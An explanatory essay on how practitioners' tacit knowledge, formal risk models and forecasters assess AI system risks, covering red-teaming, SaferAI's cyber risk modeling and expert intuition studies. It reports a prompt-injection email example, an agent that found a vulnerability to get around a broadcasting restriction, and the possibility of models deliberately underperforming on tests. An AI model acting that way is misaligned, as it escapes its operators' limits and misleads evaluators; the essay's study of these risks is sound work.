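# When tacit practitioner knowledge beats formal models in judging AI system risks

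## Practitioners, formal models and forecasters

Assessing the risk of an AI system means judging what harm it could do, how large the harm would be and how likely it is. AI companies do this before they release a model, and their customers do it, or should, before they give a model access to their files and email. Both rely on practitioners, formal models and outside forecasters, which produce different kinds of judgments.

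A practitioner is someone who works hands-on with AI systems or their security, such as an engineer who deploys them, a tester who attacks them or an analyst who investigates break-ins. Practitioners judge particular systems. An engineer might report that a coding agent (an AI system that uses software tools to program with little supervision) is fine on short jobs, makes odd mistakes on long ones, and should not have permission to delete files. That judgment may contain no number or written argument, but it is specific to that agent, its permissions and the company using it.

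A formal model is an explicit rule that turns stated inputs into a risk judgment. The simplest kind is a test with a cut-off. For example, a company might release an AI system if it solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking problems, and otherwise add safeguards first. Two people who use the same inputs get the same answer, and anyone who disagrees with the answer can look for the input that produced it.

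An outside forecaster estimates the probability that something will happen by a deadline, such as a 5% chance that an AI agent causes a billion dollars of damage before the end of 2028. Forecasters mostly rely on public information and on how often similar things have happened. Over many questions, one can check whether events a forecaster calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.

In practice, people mix these approaches. One evaluator in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who test products built on large language models, reviews outputs methodically in a spreadsheet but still describes the verdict as "based on vibes". The cut-off above also involves judgment, because someone had to choose the 20%.

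### Benchmarks, risk models and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing AI systems. In SWE-bench, for instance, an AI system gets a software project with a reported problem and writes a fix, which human-written tests then check. The score is the share of problems solved. The score becomes a formal model of risk only when someone attaches a threshold and a consequence to it. The scoring rule can also be wrong. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build software engineering agents. One of them complained that teams use the existing tests as the standard simply because they exist, even where the agent may have found a better solution.

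A risk model breaks a harm into steps, gives each step a probability or quantity, and combines them into an overall estimate. Take an AI assistant that reads and sends email for a company. An attacker can hide instructions in an incoming message that tell the assistant to forward private data. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 200 such messages arrive each year, the spam filter lets through one in ten, the assistant obeys one in twenty of those, and half of the resulting leaks get past the checks on outgoing mail. Then the expected number of leaks per year is

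200 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5,

or one every two years. If the assistant really obeys one message in five, the answer jumps to two a year. The arithmetic is trivial, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in knowing how often the assistant obeys.

One way to find out is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from war games, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice spread to computer security and from there to AI companies. In August 2023, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. According to Jessica Ji, who described the event that year for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contestants tried, among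 other things, to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

Red-teamers start with a threat model, which describes the system, its weak points and the people who might exploit them. A later CSET survey of red-teaming tools illustrates this with a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks, while one worried about con artists gives it personnel files. If a team with lockpicks fails to get in, the bank learns something about its locks but not whether a con artist could fool its staff.

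The same survey covers 23 tools and finds that some are really benchmarks. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a ready-made set of attacks, which is convenient but cannot adapt to what the target has just done. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, requires testers to supply the test data and much of the code. More than half of the evaluation tools used an AI model to score the answers, and none explicitly provided for a human scorer. So "we red-teamed the model" can describe a skilled person improvising for a week or a script that ran overnight, and only the first draws on much practitioner knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that most AI red-teaming examines only the model and ignores the users, permissions and business processes around it.

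### What practitioners do all week

Engineers who deploy AI agents now spend less of their time writing code and more of it reviewing agents' code and working out why an agent failed. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had not written a line in six months but had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines that agents wrote. A failure could come from the model, the software around it, one of its tools, or chance. Sometimes an agent's behavior changes because the company that supplies the model has updated it, even though the team has changed nothing. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good.

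Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied 20 deployment teams in depth and found that 15 had no benchmark set. These teams relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check the outputs. Teams work this way for practical reasons. For example, no public test set covers the job of an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and its team learns of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money goes missing. The figures are rough because the sample leans toward successful deployments and the researchers' own contacts.

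A red-teamer's week varies more. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One described a day spent reading about new threats, designing a test plan with colleagues, setting up the test environment, running simulated attacks and writing a report with suggested fixes. Another worked at a social media company on a team of four that divided up a list of keywords and never discussed anything beyond it. More than half of the interviewees had under a year of experience. "Practitioner" covers both veterans and recruits working from a keyword list, and it would be a mistake to credit them with the same insight.

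Security responders mostly work in a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's computers for intruders. An analyst decides which alerts matter, pulls the relevant logs, reconstructs what the intruder did and in what order, stops further damage, and writes up the incident so the next analyst can recognize the pattern. Most of this work concerns ordinary computers, but attackers can hack an AI model like any other software. Much of the work follows playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for each type of incident. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) consulted members of a commercial center for *Toss If Perishable*. They report that senior analysts rely on playbooks less than beginners do, that documented descriptions of how an analyst picks the telling sign out of the data are hard to find, and that people learn this by doing the job. *Review of human decision-making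 during computer security incident analysis* (2019) describes the craft as passed down by apprenticeship and reports no known attempt to formalize how responders decide.

### Tacit knowledge

The senior analyst has tacit knowledge that the playbook lacks. Tacit knowledge shows in what a person can do or notice, but the person has not put it into words or cannot fully do so.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. A further rule about when to apply the rules would not help, since he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on forever. At some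 point he must already know how to apply a rule without another rule to guide him. An analyst who had only memorized playbooks would have the same problem.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's conclusion. Their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls intellectualism, is that knowing how to swim is knowing, in a "practical" manner, that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. Critics find the "practical" condition obscure and suspect that it is know-how under another name. The dispute hardly matters for judging risk, because both camps accept that a person can watch a swimmer, learn that this is how to swim, and still be unable to do it.

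In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, emphasized what people know but cannot put into words. People can recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on countless small muscular adjustments without attending to them. If the cyclist concentrated entirely on the adjustments, the ride would end. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones.

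That result ought to worry anyone who interviews experts, because it means that an expert can make a sound judgment and give a false explanation for it. A red-teamer who says "this model is unsafe because of X" may be right that the model is unsafe but wrong about the reason. Polanyi still thought that tacit knowledge could be partly analyzed. Studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though in his view they never capture the knack of combining them.

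The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, splits the idea into three kinds, which he says usually occur together.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because nobody realized that anyone needed to hear it. It is common in AI work. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues that some knowledge about a software project passes only by word of mouth, so he has to ask the original developer why the code is the way it is, which a coding agent cannot do. If that unwritten reason is a safety constraint, the agent can violate it without any sign of trouble in the files.

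Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Good examples are hard to find in AI work, which happens at a keyboard. The nearest case is laboratory biology, where a person's bench skills may limit what they can do with an AI system's instructions.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living among the members. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgment of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes a similar judgment, since it depends on who is reading and what they would take the answer to mean. The "taste" that one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees saw in the best senior developers is also a judgment of this kind. Those developers can tell where to change a program and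 which change would be good. The interviewee wanted to measure taste but did not know how to define it.

Collins held that no foreseeable series of small steps could make knowledge of this last kind explicit. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that understanding ordinary language takes some tacit knowledge, which language models have clearly acquired, but leaves open whether they can acquire every form. This does not quite refute Collins, because a model that has learned a community's judgment from examples has not thereby put it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tries to put such knowledge into words, using language models to infer from experts' decisions what the experts know and write it down for novices.

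### Tacit is not the same as secret

Collins counts kept secrets as relational tacit knowledge because an outsider can learn them only through contact with the person who knows. For risk assessment, it is better to distinguish whether someone has put their knowledge into words from whether they belong to the company that built or runs the system.

Outsiders can have tacit knowledge. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students joined a security operations center as junior analysts, trained on its tools and worked regular shifts, because documents and interviews would not have taught them the job. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes fieldworkers who picked up operational know-how the same way. They needed access and practice, but not a career at the organization. A hobbyist who has spent a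 year getting chatbots to break their restrictions needs even less access, since anyone with an account can experiment with prompts.

Insiders have a great deal of explicit knowledge that outsiders can't get, such as unpublished test scores and logs of last month's incidents. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) notes that security teams, by default, do not discuss details with outsiders.

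A company can release a secret document, but an outsider who wants an engineer's feel for when an agent is about to go wrong has to work alongside the engineer or find some way to draw it out. Confusing secret knowledge with tacit knowledge also leads people to accept a bad argument. An insider who says "You would understand if you worked here" might be relying on real skill, or on a spreadsheet they could show but won't, and their pay and loyalties can bias their judgment in either case.

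### Noticing, sizing and forecasting

How well practitioners judge risk also depends on what they are asked to do. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues about an agent in a live product that ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages. The agent worked on the problem for nearly an hour, wrote many scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction.

Someone can notice that an AI system has found a way around the rules from a single case, if they recognize that the behavior is strange. They can usually check the logs to see whether it happened. This doesn't require a formula, and a formula would miss the behavior if its inputs didn't include it.

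To estimate how large the fault is, in both frequency and harm, the engineer needs to know how many times the agent ran. Three such episodes in a week are a 10% failure rate if the agent ran 30 times, and 0.01% if it ran 30,000 times. The episodes feel much the same in both cases, and people tend to forget the uneventful runs. Counting those runs calls for a formal method, and more than one count is needed because the same agent with the same settings can score differently on two runs.

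Forecasting a rare event is even harder. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each time it runs. An engineer who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster at all (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905), while a company that runs the agent a million times should expect about a hundred. The engineer's experience, however deep, contains almost no information about such disasters, because intuition becomes trustworthy only when people see outcomes often enough to correct it. A forecast for the whole industry also depends on facts the engineer cannot see, such as how many other companies run similar agents and what permissions they give them.

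## How a formal assessment turns test results into a risk estimate

A test result describes what an AI system did on a set of tasks. To estimate harm from that result, someone has to work out who would use the system, for what, how often they would succeed and what damage would follow. Engineers in other industries have done this for decades and call it probabilistic risk assessment. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to count, so the analysts broke them down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. They used fault trees, which start from an accident and work backward to its possible causes, and event trees, which start from one failure and follow what might happen next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI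 Risk Modeling*, call the study the first large-scale use of both techniques. They also warn that the approach assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor.

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a version of formal risk assessment for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to attackers who use AI to break into computers. AI companies usually rely instead on a capability test with a cut-off, which doesn't estimate how much harm to expect or how much of it added safeguards prevent.

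### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. SaferAI's team described each attack by its actor, its target and its method. Their example lists produce 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail, so they chose nine scenarios, from hobbyists sending phishing emails to nation-states stealing secrets. They favored attacks that had been common in the past and dropped duplicates, unrealistic combinations, and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference.

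An attack that nobody has listed contributes nothing to the total. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm, and argue that such new attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. An attack that people can imagine but that has never happened also contributes nothing. If no novice hacker has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, for example, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero.

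The second step splits each scenario into factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million, which is more than double even though neither factor has doubled. This increase is called uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person or group can do compared with working without it.

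The team then split the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between computers. If an attack needs every stage, the probabilities multiply. If either of two independent routes is enough, the probability of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so routes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.44.

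Splitting a risk estimate into smaller questions makes each one easier to answer, but it can lose knowledge. An expert who estimates whether a nation-state will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such break-ins turn out, including those by routes the expert would not think to name. A model that lists only three routes leaves out any fourth. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Analysts normally add a "leak" term to cover unlisted routes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity.

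### The baseline and the benchmarks

For the third step, the team estimated the risk without AI, or with AI too weak to matter, from police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases. These sources are patchy because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In one check, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it gave a reviewer, along with the reasons for those three, and he objected to all of the false ones. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one person and three planted errors. Murray and colleagues themselves worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

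The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that provide evidence about the factors. The team considered red-teaming, incident reports and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. They judged red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive than benchmarks but expensive and quickly out of date, and incident reports too scarce, so they used only benchmarks. A red-teamer's observations about a particular system therefore enter these models only if one of the experts happens to know about them.

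The team reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report bugs. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several scenarios depend on it. The team assumed that someone could extrapolate from hacking skill to the skills the benchmarks don't test.

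Gaps between a benchmark and the skill of interest are common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is a typical case), leaving about 41% with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, just over half offered any evidence of validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately. The sample ends in 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

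A test can also be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues point out that the numbers in a calculator-free math exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, contestants solving a hacking puzzle know that it has a solution, while someone probing a real company does not know whether there is a way in.

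### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Murray and colleagues require their indicators to be unsaturated, meaning the best systems still score well below the maximum. When they ran their simulations in October 2025, they put the best Cybench score at 55%. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that by April 2026 two Claude models had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, and that Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models. SaferAI's method would now give those two models and every stronger one the same estimate for any factor tied to Cybench.

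Switching to another benchmark helps for a while. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026) lists best scores of 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, two other cyber benchmarks. On a third, ExploitGym, the best score was still only 35.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how widespread the problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when statistics can no longer reliably separate the top systems and the scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. Their index is

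S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap could easily be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 did so.

Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. Some of the effect of size comes from the formula itself, which treats a test with n tasks as if it had only √n. If the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is about 0.16 for a test with 10,000 tasks and 0.83 for a test with 100. But size also matters apart from the formula, because a few lucky answers can change the ranking on a short test. For risk modeling, SaferAI prefers benchmarks with a small number of substantial, realistic tasks, but these are the soonest to stop distinguishing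 between the best systems.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved tasks, which record how a model worked through each one, still contain information about the model's ability that the scores have lost. Two models can both get full marks while one goes straight to the answer and the other stumbles into it. But methods that use transcripts to predict performance on harder tasks can fail when a new model works in a fundamentally different way.

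### From benchmark tasks to dollars

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the factors. They answer questions such as "If this is the hardest coding task that an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a crime group with full access to the system could develop this malware?" SaferAI asked for answers at about five levels of difficulty for each factor. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert made 50 estimates and could revise them after a structured discussion.

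Few people have the time or knowledge to make these estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. Most of SaferAI's results therefore depend on a model whose risk estimates were far below the human experts' in the only direct comparison.

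The experts' questions also specify the context of use, which a benchmark score does not include. In these questions, attackers have full access to the AI system with no safeguards, and the models leave out any new defenses that potential victims might adopt in response. A company assessing its own coding agent would need to know different things, such as which files the agent can delete and who reviews its work.

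The sixth step combines the estimates and their uncertainty in a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer fits a probability curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. Then it repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the damage. The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average damage. It does not show how much damage varies from one attack to the next, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

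With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage in the cyber models was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Hobbyist phishing had the largest relative increase. The estimates were considerably higher still under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

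"Seven out of nine" says little about cyberattacks in general, because the team had already left out scenarios where it expected little uplift. The phishing result is especially shaky, since neither benchmark tests phishing. The two decreases, for nation-state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are partly an artifact. The simulated experts did think that current AI tools might get in the way of these attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

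(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

A range from 1 to 15 with a most likely value of 2 has an average of 4. Narrowing the range to between 1 and 3 lowers the average to 2, which halves the expected damage even though the most likely value is still 2.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. It would be a mistake to conclude that the exercise is pointless, though.

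An outsider can find an artifact like this only because the team wrote down its ranges and formulas. Someone who disagrees with the phishing estimate can change the number they dispute, recalculate the total and see whether the change matters. All nine scenarios follow the same rules and give results in dollars, so a defender can compare them. When better data on ransomware payments arrives, the team can replace one factor and keep the rest.

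The estimates can also be checked against later events, which is much harder to do with a prediction that AI will "significantly" help criminals. One model predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware attacks (which both encrypt and steal data) per criminal group once AI solves all of BountyBench. Security companies that track these groups should be able to see a rise that large. If AI reaches that point and the rise does not come, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

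### When several steps share a cause

Suppose an attack on a company takes five steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success. The attacker has to get an employee to open an attachment, run malware on the employee's laptop, steal a password, reach the file server and copy the data. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

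Now suppose that the same monitoring program protects against the last four steps. On laptops where it is running, it stops all four, and on laptops where it is off, all four succeed. It is off on half of the laptops. Each of these steps still has a 0.5 probability of success when considered separately, but they succeed or fail together, so the answer is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

which is eight times higher.

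Each step has the same success rate in both cases, so no amount of data on those rates would reveal the difference. A security engineer at the company might still know about it, perhaps because she remembers that the developers complained about the monitoring program slowing down their laptops and somebody switched it off for them. She may never have written this down, because nobody asked her what the steps had in common.

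SaferAI's method can take her knowledge into account, because experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. The engineer would answer 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which multiply to 0.25. An expert who did not know about the laptops might answer 0.5 five times, which gives about 0.03. The formula is fine in both cases, and the second estimate is eight times too low only because that expert lacked the engineer's knowledge.

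Shared causes can also make a risk smaller. When an attacker has two alternative routes, each with a 0.5 probability of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.75 if the routes are independent, but only 0.5 if the same program blocks both.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking every pair of factors for a connection quickly becomes a lot of work, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. SaferAI's models, for example, leave out the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

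The estimates for all nine scenarios assume that the benchmark scores reflect what the AI system can really do. If the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or if the system deliberately underperformed, then all of the estimates are too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would influence the results more than any other parameter if they modeled it.

### Two kinds of model and the problem of checking them

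The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It compares SaferAI's scenario-based method with one that uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. Developers of each method co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside review of either.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, where each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. SaferAI also uses these networks, but only for calculations on separate chains of attack. The threshold method starts from a question for regulators, such as whether a certain level of harm is probable enough to justify pausing a deployment, and maps the whole system that affects the answer, including the defenses. The monitoring program in the example above would be one variable with arrows to four steps.

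In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data to supply them for new AI threats. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is a poor fit for attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. A chain of attack is easier for experts to think through, but it covers only a small part of what could happen. Workshop participants suspected that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a defender choose between two protections, but it is a bad basis for declaring a system safe.

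The participants leaned toward using several models and comparing the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage in dollars but still point to the same protection as the one that would prevent the most damage, which may be all a defender needs to know. This agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Participants also doubted that adding detail helps when data are thin, because readers may mistake a detailed guess for a measurement.

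Models of AI catastrophes are hard to validate because the catastrophes have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. An insurer, by contrast, can check a flood model against decades of floods. Modelers can vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer most, but a model whose answer barely changes can still be wrong. A better option is to test one part of the model at a time. If a model predicts how much an AI system helps novice hackers, for example, researchers can give novices the system, set them a hacking challenge and compare the results with the prediction.

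The workshop also proposed keeping a list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for each, and revisiting the list whenever something important changes. For the five-step attack, the list would include the share of laptops on which the monitoring program is off. The engineer would probably know that this share had changed long before the people maintaining the model did.

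## How experts learn to recognize danger they cannot fully describe

The security engineer who knows why the monitoring program is off can explain it when asked, but other practitioners sense that something is wrong and can't say what tipped them off. Psychologists have studied such people mostly in fire departments and hospitals, where a hunch can save a life and people soon find out whether it was right. Much of this work belongs to naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job, often under time pressure and with incomplete information.

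### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They reconstructed each incident in order and identified 156 decision points, where the officer could have acted differently. The officers rarely felt that they had chosen anything, though the interviewers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the decision points, the officers recognized the situation as familiar and did what such situations call for. They compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, even though the interviewers asked about deliberate comparisons first.

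The team summarized this as the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices cues, such as the color of the smoke, that match a pattern he has built up over earlier fires. From that pattern he forms expectations about what will happen next, and one typical response comes to mind. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out in this particular building. He gives the order if the response works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and moves on to the next response if it fails. The most critical claim in Gary Klein's short later summary, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option a plausible one.

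One officer arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down over a sign support while two firefighters held her arms and legs. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front, but when he imagined turning her over to attach it, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device had the same problem. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which can be buckled from behind. He imagined using it and ordered it brought out. He decided in less than a minute, without comparing the devices with each other.

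The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The model explains both his speed and his mistake, since someone who stops at the first option that seems to work may never think of a better one.

Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly, and some of the incidents included errors of judgment. The accounts come from memory, and the team did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. So the study is good evidence that experts under pressure rely on recognition, but it does not show how often recognition leads to the right decision.

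In one case, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers concluded that he was reacting to an unusual combination of heat, noise and response to water. An engineer who says that an AI agent "feels off" may be reacting in the same way to a run that differs from hundreds of earlier ones, without knowing which difference matters.

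### Intuition as recognition

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt this definition partly because it demystifies intuition. By this definition, a nurse notices that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way as anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

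Chess provides some of the best evidence. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe experiments in which players looked briefly at a board and then tried to recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games much better than novices did, but they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage evidently came from the meaningful patterns they had learned, 50,000 to 100,000 by one estimate, rather than from better memory in general.

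Practice also makes skills harder to explain. A learner driver talks herself through every step, but after thousands of hours she does them automatically and loses track of what they are. Other cues are hard to put into words from the start. One of the fire officers ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, and the researchers concluded that people learn to tell safe roofs from dangerous ones only by walking on both.

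Experts can do worse when they work from a written list of what to look for. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first helped trainees, probably because they would otherwise have missed some of the features. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way. A company that turns its best tester's habits into a checklist might therefore help its new staff but make that tester less accurate if it requires her to use the checklist too.

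### The nurses who spotted infections early

In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) recount a case from a neonatal intensive care unit. An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee when a baby caught her eye as she walked past. His skin was blotchy, his color was off and his belly was slightly rounded. She checked the chart and saw that his temperature was unstable. She also noticed that his heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. She went straight to the doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

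The trainee had noticed the baby's temperature falling over four readings and turned up the heat in the incubator. She and her supervisor had the same facts, but she took the readings to mean that the baby was cold, while her supervisor took them to mean that he was sick.

This case fits poorly with an older theory that people detect a problem once enough discrepancies accumulate. The supervisor was worried at first glance, before she had collected most of the signs, and the trainee did not see the falling temperature as a sign of illness. Software that raises an alarm after a certain number of oddities has a similar limitation, because somebody must first decide what counts as odd.

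Beth Crandall and her colleagues studied nurses who could detect infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. When the researchers asked about specific incidents, they found that the nurses were relying on many different cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on general medical knowledge would have misread them.

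Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital, then built a training program that spread widely. The confirmation makes it unlikely that the cues were peculiar to one ward, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since nurses at two hospitals could share a mistaken belief. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to count how many babies with and without the cues turned out to be infected. Klein, Pliske and colleagues treat such interviews as a source of hypotheses because people can misremember what they saw.

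A later study shows how much of a hunch an interviewer can turn into rules. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the newborns who get it. She asked for a case in which the nurse's suspicion was right, one in which it was wrong, and one in which the nurse missed the early signs. Many textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late, but the nurses' accounts showed a sequence. With one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly, they watched the baby more closely. With two or more, plus signs of infection, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. With a late sign, such as a discolored abdomen, they called a doctor immediately. A beginner can follow these rules but still has to learn what a worrying change of color looks like.

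Militello was surprised to find little difference between the 14 veterans, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the five newer nurses, who averaged two. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the job. It is also possible that interviews mostly capture what people can put into words, and veterans and newer staff may differ least in that. Five newer nurses are too few to show which explanation is right. Years of service are a poor substitute for evidence of skill, as is a red-teamer's job title.

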